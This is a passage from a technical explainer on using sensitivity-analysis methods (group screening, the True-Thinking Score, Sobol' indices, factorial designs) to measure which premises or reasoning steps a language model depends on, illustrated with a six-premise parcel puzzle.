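Most random contexts also lack about half the units, so they may be unrealistic inputs. The conditional method used on GPT-2's backup heads, which disables one part and then tests the others, stays closer to the full input. When the first deletion is chosen at random from the other five premises, this method exposes premise *a* two times in five, about as often as a random path does. It always leaves the model at least four of its six premises.

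### Removing blocks and splitting them

When an input has hundreds of units, even a few paths may require too many model runs. Group screening starts by switching whole blocks of units together. Woods and Lewis trace the idea to laboratories that pooled blood samples to find people with a disease and retested individuals only when their pool tested positive.

Sequential bifurcation repeatedly splits the blocks of units that affect the output. The researcher first runs the model with all units present and then with none. If the outputs differ, the researcher splits the units into two blocks and runs the model with only the first block present. The first block's effect is the change from the empty input to this run, and the second block's effect is the change from this run to the full input. The researcher discards any block with no effect and keeps splitting the others until only single units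 remain. If only one of 64 units affects the output and the effects are additive, this takes eight runs, compared with 65 for a single-removal test.

The procedure requires additivity, as the six premises show. Keeping all six gives 1, and removing them all gives 0. Keeping *a* to *d* gives 1, so the researcher correctly discards *e* and *f*. Keeping only *a* and *b* also gives 1, so the researcher discards *c* and *d*, which appear to contribute nothing. Finally, keeping *a* alone gives 0, so the researcher attributes the whole effect to *b*. After five runs, the procedure has found only one of the four premises that matter.

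As a safeguard, Woods and Lewis describe pairing each run with its mirror image, in which every present unit is absent and every absent unit is present. Each block's effect is then the average of its effects in the two sequences. For the six premises, this takes ten runs and selects *b* and *c*. It still misses *a* and *d*, but the disagreement with the first result shows that the premises interact.

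Even without interactions, the procedure can miss influential premises whose effects have opposite signs. Suppose the premise that Dana signed for the parcel raises the model's probability of naming her by 0.3, and the premise that she was on leave that day lowers it by 0.3. If both are in the same block, adding the block leaves the probability unchanged, and the researcher discards both premises.

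How serious this is depends on what the researcher knows in advance. Saltelli and colleagues argue that modelers rarely know the sign of every effect. Woods and Lewis are more optimistic, since modelers often know the signs and the risk can be modest when few inputs matter. Most premises of a textbook problem probably help, apart from deliberate distractors. A long reasoning trace is less suitable because it may contain errors as well as the steps that correct them.

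As a partial remedy, Campolongo and colleagues apply the mean absolute effect to groups of inputs. Each path starts from a random set and switches all members of a group together, so some may enter the set as others leave. In the example, when the signature enters as the leave notice leaves, both changes favor Dana and the probability rises by 0.6. When both enter or both leave, their effects cancel. The group's mean absolute effect is 0.3 instead of zero, and *r* paths through *g* groups take only *r*(*g* + 1) runs.

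### The True-Thinking Score

In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues published a test for reasoning traces that likewise measures each step in more than one context. A 2026 revision added results for newer and larger models. They explain in a post that a step can contribute in an "and" mode, jointly with earlier steps, or in an "or" mode, where either the step or the earlier ones are enough. For example, a later check of a result contributes in the "or" mode. Changing the check while the earlier steps are intact may have no effect, so they also test it with the earlier steps disturbed.

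Let *S*(step, context) be the probability that the model gives its original answer, with 1 meaning intact and 0 meaning perturbed. The True-Thinking Score is

½ ( |*S*(1, 1) − *S*(0, 1)| + |*S*(1, 0) − *S*(0, 0)| ).

The first difference measures how much the step matters when all earlier steps are intact, and the second measures the same thing when they have all been altered. Both resemble elementary effects, except that the researchers choose the two contexts instead of drawing them at random. The test takes four runs per step.

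Zhao and colleagues perturb a step by adding a random amount between −3 and 3 to each of its numbers, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers. They leave out everything after the step and prompt the model for its final result. A step counts as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning the two differences add up to no more than one percentage point.

The table shows the share of decorative steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. Three of the figures come from *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a replication by the AI company Thinking Machines on 50 problems per model.

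| Model | Decorative steps | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | about 35% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | nearly 30% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B | nearly 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.1% | Thinking Machines |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.1% | Thinking Machines |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.3% | Thinking Machines |

High scores are rare. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7.

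The replication probably overstates the decorative share, because it measures the probability of the correct answer, whereas the original measures the probability of the answer the model gave. When a model is going to answer incorrectly, the probability of the correct answer may stay near zero however the steps are changed. Thinking Machines found scores near zero on problems the models got wrong, which were 42% of the problems for Qwen3.5-4B and 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1. This could also explain part of the apparent improvement with model size.

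The second context adds information. Zhao and colleagues compared the internal activations of high-scoring and low-scoring steps, and used the difference to make a model follow a step it had ignored or ignore one it had followed. The intervention changed the answer in 10.0% of cases in one test and 41.6% in the other when they selected steps using only the intact context, and in 38.0% and 62.5% when they used both contexts.

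Two contexts are still too few for the parcel puzzle. Suppose the model writes premises *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as steps in that order, and perturbing a step makes that step useless.

| Step | Effect with earlier steps intact | Effect with earlier steps perturbed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only *b* scores above zero, the same result as in sequential bifurcation. Step *a* scores zero because the test leaves out later steps, so *a* never appears with its partner. Step *d* scores zero because perturbing all the earlier steps disables the floor route but also *c*, which *d* needs. The score can therefore detect a one-step backup, but not a backup of several steps. A random path could detect *d* if it tested *d* with *c* present and *a* absent.

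A step's score also depends on the order of the steps. If the signature and the camera footage are each sufficient, whichever comes first scores 1 and the other scores 0.5. The first steps of any joint inference will score low on this test even if the answer depends on them, because the steps that complete the inference are missing. This could help explain why Zhao and colleagues and Thinking Machines both report higher scores toward the end of a trace. Thinking Machines takes the pattern as a sign that early steps explore without making progress.

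Perturbing the context may also fail to remove the answer. One of the paper's examples of a decorative step is a check on a trigonometry problem whose answer is cot *x*. Altering the check in the perturbed context changed the model's confidence by less than a trillionth. However, Zhao and colleagues change only numbers in the earlier steps, and "cot *x*" contains none, so the answer was still in the context. The example shows that the check was unnecessary when the answer was already there, but not that the model would have ignored the check otherwise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture every causal pathway.

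### Pruning as a check by joint removal

If low-scoring steps can substitute for one another, removing many of them together should make the model get the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran this test on Nemotron3-Super-120B with MATH problems. They ranked the steps by score, removed a share of them and prompted the model again with the remaining steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the model's accuracy, and removing 70% lowered it somewhat further. Removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly, so the model was not answering from the question alone.

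The parcel puzzle shows how this test can detect hidden dependence. If all six premises are treated as steps, *b* scores 0.5 and the other five score zero. Removing the lower-scoring half means deleting three of those five, which can happen in ten ways. In five of them, the model loses both routes and can no longer name Dana. If such dependence were common in Nemotron's traces, pruning half the steps should have done much more damage.

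Campolongo and colleagues checked their screening results in a similar way. After screening a 56-input model of atmospheric chemistry with ten paths, they varied the 14 weakest inputs as a group. The group accounted for less than 1% of the variation in each of the model's five outputs, so the screening had not missed a large joint effect among those inputs.

The pruning result depends on which reasoning steps are removed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that performance barely suffers after removing half of the steps, but Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half and tested only one model.

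They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 pruned traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of one third. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but that is roughly the share of tokens that remained. On grade-school problems, which were not in the training data, traces became 20% shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

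Pruning shows that the model can do without the low-scoring steps as long as it keeps the others, but those steps aren't necessarily decorative. Removing *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* from the parcel puzzle leaves the floor route complete and the answer unchanged, but *c* and *d* would still supply the answer if *a* or *b* turned out to be false. To detect this backup role, the researcher would have to remove some high-scoring steps too and compare the results with and without the low-scoring ones.

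## Dividing the variance of the answer among premises and their combinations

Screening the parcel puzzle shows that premise *a* interacts with something, but not with what. A variance decomposition can identify the other premises involved. The researcher keeps or drops each unit at random, measures how much the output varies across the resulting sets, and divides that variance into a share for each unit, each pair and each larger group. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, trace the decomposition to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. The shares are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'.

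### Splitting the response function into terms

Suppose the researcher keeps each unit with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *f*<sub>0</sub> be the average output over all the sets this produces. The term for unit *i* is the amount by which the average moves once the state of *i* is known:

*f*<sub>*i*</sub> = (average output given the state of *i*) − *f*<sub>0</sub>.

The term for a pair is whatever the two single terms leave unexplained:

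*f*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (average output given the states of *i* and *j*) − *f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*<sub>*j*</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>.

The term for a larger group is likewise the average output given the states of all its members, minus *f*<sub>0</sub> and the terms for every smaller group inside it. For the group of all *k* units, no units are left to average over, so that average is *f*(*S*) itself and all the terms add up exactly to *f*(*S*).

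The table shows the terms for the two redundant clues, the signature and the camera footage, when *p* is one half.

| Clues kept | Output | *f*<sub>0</sub> | Signature term | Footage term | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Signature only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Footage only | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

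Each of the three varying terms has a variance of 1/16, and these variances add up to the output's variance of 3/16. The variances add up this way for any response function, as long as the units are independent. Each term averages to zero over the states of any one of its units, with the other units held fixed. For any two different terms, at least one unit appears in only one of them, so averaging their product over that unit gives zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

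### First-order, second-order and total indices

Let *V* be the variance of the output. The first-order index of unit *i* is the variance of its own term as a share of *V*, and the second-order index of a pair is the same for the pair's term:

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = Var(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *V*,  *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Var(*f*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / *V*.

The total index *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the sum of the shares of every group that contains *i*, including *i* by itself.

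*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes the two main indices in more practical terms. An input's first-order index is the expected fall in variance from fixing that input, and its total index is the fraction of variance that would remain after fixing all the others.

The difference *T*<sub>*i*</sub> − *S*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how much the unit interacts with the others. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states that it is zero exactly when *f* is the sum of a part that depends only on *i* and a part that depends only on the other units. For units that are either present or absent, the difference equals *p*(1 − *p*) / *V* times the variance of the unit's elementary effects, so it measures the same spread as a screening study.

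With *p* at one half, the indices for two units are as follows.

| Case | First-order, each unit | Pair | Total, each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either clue suffices | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Clues work only together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total indices add up to more than 1 whenever there are interactions, because each unit's total index includes the whole share of every group it belongs to. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that total indices do not quantify individual interactions, so a researcher who wants to know which units *a* interacts with needs the second-order indices.

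### Walsh coefficients and the six premises

When *p* is one half, all the terms are simpler to calculate. Let each unit have a variable *z* that is +1 if the unit is present and −1 if it is absent. A group's Walsh coefficient, also called a Boolean Fourier coefficient, is the average, over all 2<sup>*k*</sup> sets, of each set's output multiplied by the *z* values of the group's members. The group's term is this coefficient times the product of its *z* values. Since that product is always +1 or −1, the variance of the term is the coefficient squared. Ferrere and colleagues note that this shortcut matches the variance decomposition only for independent units that are present half the time.

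The two-clue cases then become

- either clue suffices: 3/4 + *z*<sub>1</sub>/4 + *z*<sub>2</sub>/4 − *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>/4;
- clues work only together: 1/4 + *z*<sub>1</sub>/4 + *z*<sub>2</sub>/4 + *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>/4;
- coin: 1/2 + *z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub>/2.

A single unit's coefficient is half its main effect. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its contrast, averaged over the states of the other units.

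For the six premises, the output is *ab* + *cd* − *abcd*. Replacing *a* with (1 + *z*<sub>*a*</sub>)/2, and the other letters likewise, gives all the coefficients. The average output is 7/16 and the variance is 63/256.

| Group | Coefficient | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 3/16 each | 1/7 each |
| *ab*, *cd* | 3/16 each | 1/7 each |
| *ac*, *ad*, *bc*, *bd* | −1/16 each | 1/63 each |
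| *abc*, *abd*, *acd*, *bcd* | −1/16 each | 1/63 each |
| *abcd* | −1/16 | 1/63 |
| Any group with an irrelevant premise | 0 | 0 |

The first-order indices add up to 4/7, so interactions account for the other 3/7 of the variance. The total index of *a* is the sum of the shares of the eight groups that contain it, which is 24/63, or 8/21. Unlike the screening scores, the second-order indices also show which premises interact. The share of *ab* is nine times that of *ac*, so *a* interacts mainly with *b*.

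The full table takes 64 runs for six premises and about a million for twenty. *SPEX* (2025), a method for language models with masked inputs, needs fewer runs because it assumes that the function is sparse, meaning that most of these coefficients are close to zero.

### The missing sign

Redundancy and conjunction have the same indices, 1/3 for each clue and 1/3 for the pair. The pair coefficient is −1/4 for redundancy and +1/4 for conjunction, but squaring removes the sign, which is the only difference that matters.

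The same is true with more than two clues. Exchanging present with absent and right with wrong in any response function turns every redundancy into a conjunction. The coefficients of single units and triples stay the same, and those of pairs and groups of four change sign, so none of the squares changes. In the parcel puzzle, this exchange turns a model that needs either both floor premises or both bicycle premises into one that needs at least one of each. The two models have identical indices of every order. The coefficient of *ab* is +3/16 in the first, because the floor premises help only as a pair, and −3/16 in the second, because either can replace the other.

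A researcher should therefore report the signed contrast for any pair with a large index. In the parcel puzzle, the average contrast is +0.75 for *ab* and −0.25 for *ac*. The average can be zero even when two premises interact. This happens if either premise is enough on its own in half of the contexts and both are needed in the other half. The second-order index is then also zero, and the dependence appears only in the terms for larger groups of premises.

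### How often units are kept

The researcher chooses *p*, the probability that each clue is present, and it need not be one half. The indices depend heavily on this choice. For two redundant clues, the pair's share of the variance is *p* / (2 − *p*). For two clues that work only together, it is (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*).

| Probability of keeping each clue | Pair's share, either suffices | Pair's share, both needed | Pair's share, coin |
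|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/19 | 9/11 | 9/41 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9/11 | 1/19 | 9/41 |

At *p* = 0.9, the footage is nearly always there, so the signature rarely changes the answer and its first-order index falls to 1/11. Almost all the remaining variance comes from the rare sets in which both clues are missing. The same model can look mostly additive or mostly interactive depending on the *p* chosen for the experiment. For the six premises, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the interactions' share of the variance from 43% to 70%.

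Every sensitivity analysis of this kind depends on a probability distribution for the inputs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol’ indices to distributional uncertainty*, point out that the user must specify this distribution beforehand or assume one implicitly. For a river simulation, the distribution might come from rainfall records, but there is usually no such record for a question with some of its premises missing.

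A high *p* keeps most sets close to the full input, which partly addresses the worry about unrealistic inputs, but the output then changes little in most runs. With two redundant clues, the variance of the output falls from 0.1875 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.0099 at *p* = 0.9, where only one set in a hundred loses both clues. So 9/11 is a large share of a very small variance, and a researcher who reports the share should also report *V*. When the input is small enough to run every subset once, the researcher need not choose one value of *p*, because the stored outputs give the indices for any *p* without further runs.

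### Estimating the indices with two lists of random sets

Longer inputs require estimating the indices from a sample. The direct method fixes one unit, averages the output over *M* random settings of the others, and repeats this *M* times. For *k* units, this takes *M*²*k* runs, or 60,000 for *M* = 100 and six units. The course note *Saltelli Algorithm* calls this computation prohibitive when there are many inputs.

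The usual alternative draws two lists of random sets and mixes them. Tarantola and Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, recommend the version in *Variance based sensitivity analysis of model output* (2010) for independent inputs. It works like this:

1. Draw *N* random sets for list A and another *N* for list B.
2. For each unit *i*, make a mixed list by copying list A and replacing only the state of unit *i* with its state in list B.
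3. Run the model on list A, list B and all *k* mixed lists, which takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs.
4. Compare each mixed set with its counterparts in list A and list B.

A mixed set differs from its counterpart in list A only in unit *i*. Half the average squared difference between their outputs therefore estimates the variance that remains when everything except *i* is fixed, and dividing by *V* gives the total index:

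*T*<sub>*i*</sub> ≈ average of (*f*(A) − *f*(mixed))² / 2*V*.

The same mixed set shares only unit *i* with its counterpart in list B, since the rest of the two sets comes from separate draws. Half the average squared difference here estimates the variance that remains when *i* alone is fixed, so

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> ≈ 1 − average of (*f*(B) − *f*(mixed))² / 2*V*.

Suppose a set in list A keeps *b*, *d* and *e*, and its counterpart in list B keeps *a* and *c*. The mixed set for premise *a* then keeps *a*, *b*, *d* and *e*. The output is 1 for the mixed set and 0 for the set from list A, so this comparison raises the total index of *a*.

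With *N* = 100, the method takes 800 runs for six premises, while testing every combination takes only 64 and gives an exact result. For ten premises, it takes 1,200 runs, compared with 1,024 for every combination. The method saves runs only when there are more than ten premises. With 22, it takes 2,400 runs instead of 4.2 million.

The recipe was designed for numeric inputs, and it wastes effort on units that are either present or absent. At *p* = 0.5, a unit has the same state in both lists half the time, so half of the mixed sets are identical to the sets they came from. At *p* = 0.9, 82% are identical. It is better to switch the unit every time, average the squared changes in output and multiply by *p*(1 − *p*) / *V*. With 100 comparisons, this lowers the standard error of premise *a*'s total index from about 0.08 to 0.05. The original recipe would need 2.6 times as many runs to match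 that.

### Small indices

Small first-order indices are much harder to estimate than small total indices, as Owen (2012) explains in *Better estimation of small Sobol’ sensitivity indices*. The total index is an average of squared changes, which are all exactly zero if a unit has no effect. The standard estimate of a first-order index compares two sets that have only that unit in common. Differences in the other units add noise to the comparison, and this noise doesn't shrink as the index does.

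For an irrelevant premise in the parcel puzzle, the standard error of the first-order index is about 1/√*N*, or 0.1 when *N* is 100. The true index of premise *a* is only 0.14, so the estimates for the relevant and irrelevant premises would overlap. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take *N* = 2,500, or 20,000 runs for six premises.

A large average output can make small sensitivity indices even harder to estimate. Sobol' and Myshetskaya (2008), in *Monte Carlo estimators for small sensitivity indices*, warn that the standard algorithm may lose accuracy when an index is very small. Owen describes their test on a function with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. After 256,000 samples, the original estimate of the smallest index was still more than twice the true value. Subtracting a constant close to the mean from every output removes most of this error. It makes sense to do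 the same for a language model that is right in 95% of runs, because its mean score is also several times the standard deviation.

Owen's estimator multiplies two changes in output, each from changing the unit in a separately drawn context. When the unit is a premise that is either present or absent, each change is an elementary effect. An irrelevant premise therefore scores exactly zero, as it does on the total index. Each sample needs four outputs instead of two or three, but on the same test function the estimator was more than 4,000 times as efficient as an earlier improvement for an index of 0.048. This advantage holds only for small indices. On another function, it was about 5.5 times as efficient for indices of 0.01 but only three quarters as efficient for indices of 0.165.

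Small errors also add up when there are many units. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, tested a model with 1,000 inputs, 990 of which had indices of around 0.0001. With 1,000 samples, noise made the estimated first-order indices add up to far more than 1, which the true indices cannot do. They propose a rule for discarding indices too small to tell apart from zero.

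Portone and colleagues use runs that were not arranged in matched lists. For each premise, they sort the existing runs into those that include it and those that don't, then compare the two averages. All the first-order indices therefore come from the same *N* runs, however many units there are. They leave out total indices because those need far more samples under this approach. If the output has no random noise, a researcher can still get the overall share of interactions by subtracting the sum of the first-order indices from 1, after correcting for noise in the estimates. With 200 runs and 22 steps, chance alone would add about 0.005 to each uncorrected index and 0.11 to the sum, so the share of interactions would be underestimated.

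### Random answers as another source of variance

When the output is a sampled answer, some of its variance comes from the sampling. The decomposition can treat this as one more input, with a share of its own. Suppose the model names Dana 90% of the time when it has a complete route and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The variance of a single answer is then 0.2475, and it divides as follows:

- 4/11 from the four relevant premises separately;
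- 3/11 from interactions among premises;
- 4/11 from sampling.

A researcher who ignores the randomness in sampled answers will overestimate the interactions. Subtracting the first-order indices from 1 gives 7/11, more than twice the correct figure. The total indices will also be too high, because each comparison draws two new answers and counts any difference between them as an effect of the unit. In this example, the two irrelevant premises would each have a total index of 4/11 instead of zero, and *a* would have 20/33 instead of 8/33.

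In the extreme case, the model answers correctly 80% of the time no matter which premises it has. Every premise then has a first-order index of 0 and an apparent total index of 1. The coin puzzle has the same pattern, so an answer that doesn't depend on the input looks like one that depends on all the premises jointly.

The remedy is the same as in screening, except that the researcher subtracts the estimated noise variance from the numerator of each total index.

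### Units that are not independent

The variances add up to the total only if the researcher keeps or drops each unit independently. Independence is easy to arrange when deleting sentences at random, but it fails when the experiment imitates realistic omissions, such as losing everything from one witness, or when the model writes the later steps itself.

In one example, two clues, a signature and some footage, each add 0.5 to the probability of the right answer, with no interaction. Each is present half the time, but they usually come together: 40% of sets have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. The usual formulas give each clue a first-order index of 0.8 and a total index of 0.2. The first-order indices add up to 1.6, and the gap that should measure interaction is −0.6. The signature's first-order index is inflated because it includes some of the effect of the footage that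 tends to accompany it. Its total index is lowered because the signature seldom varies once the footage is fixed.

A generalized version of the decomposition handles such cases by requiring each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller groups inside it. Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit formula for inputs with a limited number of values and show that its solution is unique if every combination of values can occur. The shares no longer have to add up to the variance, because terms for different units may be correlated.

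If some combinations never occur, several decompositions fit the same runs. In the ticket example, a model that writes its own steps rarely produces step 5 (the total for four tickets) without step 3 (the price of one). Suppose the answer is right with both steps and wrong with step 3 alone or with neither. The contrast is then 0 if step 5 alone would give the right answer and +1 if it would not, and we can't tell which from the three observed outputs.

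Ferrere and colleagues deal with this by preferring the simplest decomposition, which assigns as much as possible to single units and pairs. That is a reasonable convention for summarizing data, but it favors the answer "no interaction" wherever the data don't determine whether there is one. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) finds that, in practice, the required lack of correlation is hard to achieve exactly with finite samples, and it estimates effects only up to pairs.

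For reasoning tests, it is usually better to avoid the problem. If two premises always appear or disappear together, the researcher can treat them as one unit, which also reduces the number of runs. If they can be separated, the researcher can delete them independently, which produces some odd inputs but gives every variance term a definite value.

### From image regions to words

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied these indices to explaining neural networks. Their main experiments used image classifiers. They divided each picture into an 11-by-11 grid, faded the 121 regions toward a plain background by random amounts, and estimated each region's total index with *N* = 32. This took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per picture, about half as many as RISE, an earlier method based on random masks.

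To test the scores, they grayed out the highest-scoring regions first and measured how quickly the classifier lost confidence, with lower results being better. On one network, total indices scored 0.121 and RISE 0.127. Covering one region at a time scored 0.350, worse than the 0.235 for a random order, and it did worse than random on all four networks. Redundancy between neighboring regions could explain why single removals were uninformative, but hardly why they did worse than chance, so something else was probably wrong with that comparison.

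Fel and colleagues also compare first-order and total indices. For a picture of a lynx, they interpret the difference to mean that the ear tips matter only if an eye is visible. The two indices can show that the ear tips interact with other regions, but showing that they interact with the eye would take a second-order index.

The results for text were different. Fel and colleagues trained two classifiers on film reviews and deleted up to 20 words per sentence, again starting with the highest scores. For the classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, ranking words by single deletions gave the best result, 0.531, compared with 0.662 for total indices. They attribute this to the keeping probability, because their method removed about half of the words at a time, often including those that supported the classification. When they lowered the share removed to about 5%, the result for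 total indices improved to 0.527.

This is direct evidence that the choice of *p* matters in practice. It doesn't show that single deletions are enough, because the benchmark starts from the complete sentence and so favors scores measured near it. Part of the original gap also arose because the total index has no sign. A word that counts against the verdict can have a high total index, even though deleting it makes the classifier more confident. Giving each index the sign of the word's single-deletion effect improved the result from 0.662 to 0.598, with no change in how many words were removed.

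*COCKATIEL* (2023) later used total indices to rank the concepts it had found in the internal representation of a text classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It perturbed these concepts rather than the words.

### Interchange-Sobol

In June 2026, Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied a similar index to the inner parts of two small language models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They treated each layer's attention block and its other main block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), as separate components, which gives 24 in GPT-2 small. For each component, they disturbed 500 prompts in two ways:

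- swapping in the component's output from a different but comparable prompt;
- replacing the component's output with zero.

They measured the model's margin for the right answer over a wrong one, averaged the squared change in this margin, and divided the result by twice the margin's variance, as in the formula for a total index.

On questions of fact, the index of the first MLP in GPT-2 was 0.103 higher for swapping than for zeroing, a ratio of 2.31. The MLP ranked first of 24 components by the swapping index, but between 9th and 13th by standard measures of importance. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the MLP's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from 1st place to 95th.

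Guo and colleagues then varied what the two prompts had in common. The swapping index was 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed, 0.172 when the prompts shared a subject, and only 0.081 when they shared a relation, such as who owns something. The first MLP therefore seems to carry information about the kind of question. The pattern reversed in a late attention block, where sharing a subject lowered the index from 0.067 to 0.014.

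A joint test supported the ranking. With the other 22 components set to zero, the model kept 70.0% accuracy using the two top-ranked components, compared with 57.4% using the two ranked highest by zeroing.

Part of the ratio of 2.31 comes from arithmetic. Suppose a component adds an amount to the margin that varies between prompts around an average of zero. Zeroing the component removes one such amount. Swapping replaces it with another, and the difference between two independent amounts has twice the variance of one, so the ratio would be 2 without any interaction. The comparison mainly measures how much a component's contribution varies between prompts relative to its average size, which fits the idea that the component carries content.

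The index is also less sensitive to joint dependence than its name suggests. A true total index for one component averages over independent changes in all the other components. Guo and colleagues disturb one component at a time, leave the rest as the prompt produced them, and estimate no first-order or second-order indices. Two components that carry the same information could therefore both score near zero, as in any single-removal test. The paper accounts for this with an error term that grows with the dependence between components. Because a true index cannot exceed 1, the paper also treats any higher value as a warning that the intervention has put the model in an abnormal state, though an index below 1 does not rule out backup components.

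### Interactions between facts in a prompt

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, come closer to testing joint reasoning. Each prompt gives the months when a conference starts and ends, plus a third month. The model has to name the month that is as long after the third month as the conference's end is after its start. If the conference runs from January to March and the third month is May, the answer is July, two months later. Knowing any two of the three months leaves every answer equally likely. The correct answer is therefore a pure three-way interaction, a larger version of the coin puzzle.

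They ran Llama-3.1-8B on all combinations of months and split its internal activation at the last word into terms for single months, pairs and all three. They then removed one term at a time and let the model finish. Removing the interaction between the first two months hurt performance most around layers 15 to 17 of 32, and removing the three-way interaction hurt it most after that. This matches a calculation that first finds the interval between the first two months and then adds it to the third. When they kept only the three-way interaction and the average activation in the later layers, the model performed better than it did without intervention.

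The other two pairs of months also produced clear interaction terms, but removing those terms barely affected accuracy. An interaction in a model's activations therefore does not prove that the answer depends on it. The researchers decomposed the activations rather than the answer, and they replaced months with other months rather than omitting any.

In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) decomposed a model's answer exactly. Single items accounted for 87.3% of the variance and pairs for another 9.5%, but the items were animal names with no bearing on the question. Interactions would probably account for a larger share if the items were premises that the model had to combine.

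### No application to premises or steps so far

No published study appears to have calculated Sobol' indices for the premises of a question or for the steps of a reasoning trace. The nearest work uses Shapley values. *SalaMAnder* (2025) assigns them to the mathematical expressions in a reasoning trace, and Berghaus and colleagues assigned them to the sentences of StepGame stories. Shapley values divide each group's joint contribution equally among its members, so the scores include interactions but don't show which units interacted, or whether those units were redundant or worked only together.

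Berghaus and colleagues could fill this gap without running their model again, because an exact decomposition requires only the model's output for every subset of sentences, which they already have. The signed coefficients would show whether the links of a chain form a conjunction, as the logic of the stories implies. Recalculating the indices at *p* = 0.9 would show how much of that interaction remains when the stories are nearly complete. They could also use the same data to test their suggestion that distractors mislead the model mainly after deletions have broken the chain.

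## Factorial designs and the cost of testing combinations

Researchers usually estimate Sobol' indices from randomly drawn sets of units. They can often learn more from the same number of runs by choosing the sets deliberately, so that the effects of different units and pairs can be told apart. Factorial designs do this by varying many factors at once, as Telford explains in *A Brief Introduction to Design of Experiments* (2007).

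### How fast the combinations multiply

| Units | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 64 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10<sup>30</sup> |

Each extra unit doubles the number of subsets, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of units. With 20 units, a researcher can test the full input, every single removal and every pair of removals in 211 runs, about as many as ten of Morris's random paths require. With 100 units, the same test takes 5,051 runs, and adding all removals of three units brings the total to 166,751.

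These totals are also lower limits for other designs. Twenty units have 20 main effects and 190 pair interactions, which together with the average output make 211 unknown numbers. Determining all of them requires at least 211 different sets, unless the researcher assumes that many of the effects are zero.

### Full factorials and half fractions

In a full factorial design, the researcher runs every combination once. A unit's main effect is the average output of the runs that include it minus the average output of the runs that don't. Every run therefore contributes to the estimate of every effect.

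A half fraction tests half of the combinations. Suppose the parcel puzzle has three premises: the signature, the camera footage and the irrelevant fact that the office has two elevators. The model names Dana if it is given either of the first two. The researcher lists the four combinations of signature and footage, then adds the elevator premise to those where both clues are present or both are absent.

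| Signature | Footage | Elevators | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Present | 0 |
| Present | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| Absent | Present | Absent | 1 |
| Present | Present | Present | 1 |

The average output is 1 with the signature and 0.5 without it, so its main effect is 0.5, which is correct. The average is 0.5 with the elevators and 1 without them, but this apparent effect of −0.5 comes from the redundancy between the two clues. The researcher added the elevators only in the two runs where the clues were both present or both absent, so the comparison that measures the elevators' effect also measures the interaction between the clues. Statisticians call this aliasing, or confounding.

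*Process Improvement*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives data for three factors that can each be set low or high. The eight outputs range from 33 to 63. The table compares the main effects from all eight runs with those from each half fraction.

| Factor | All eight runs | One half | The other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 16 | −13 |
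| 3 | 6.5 | 10 | 3 |

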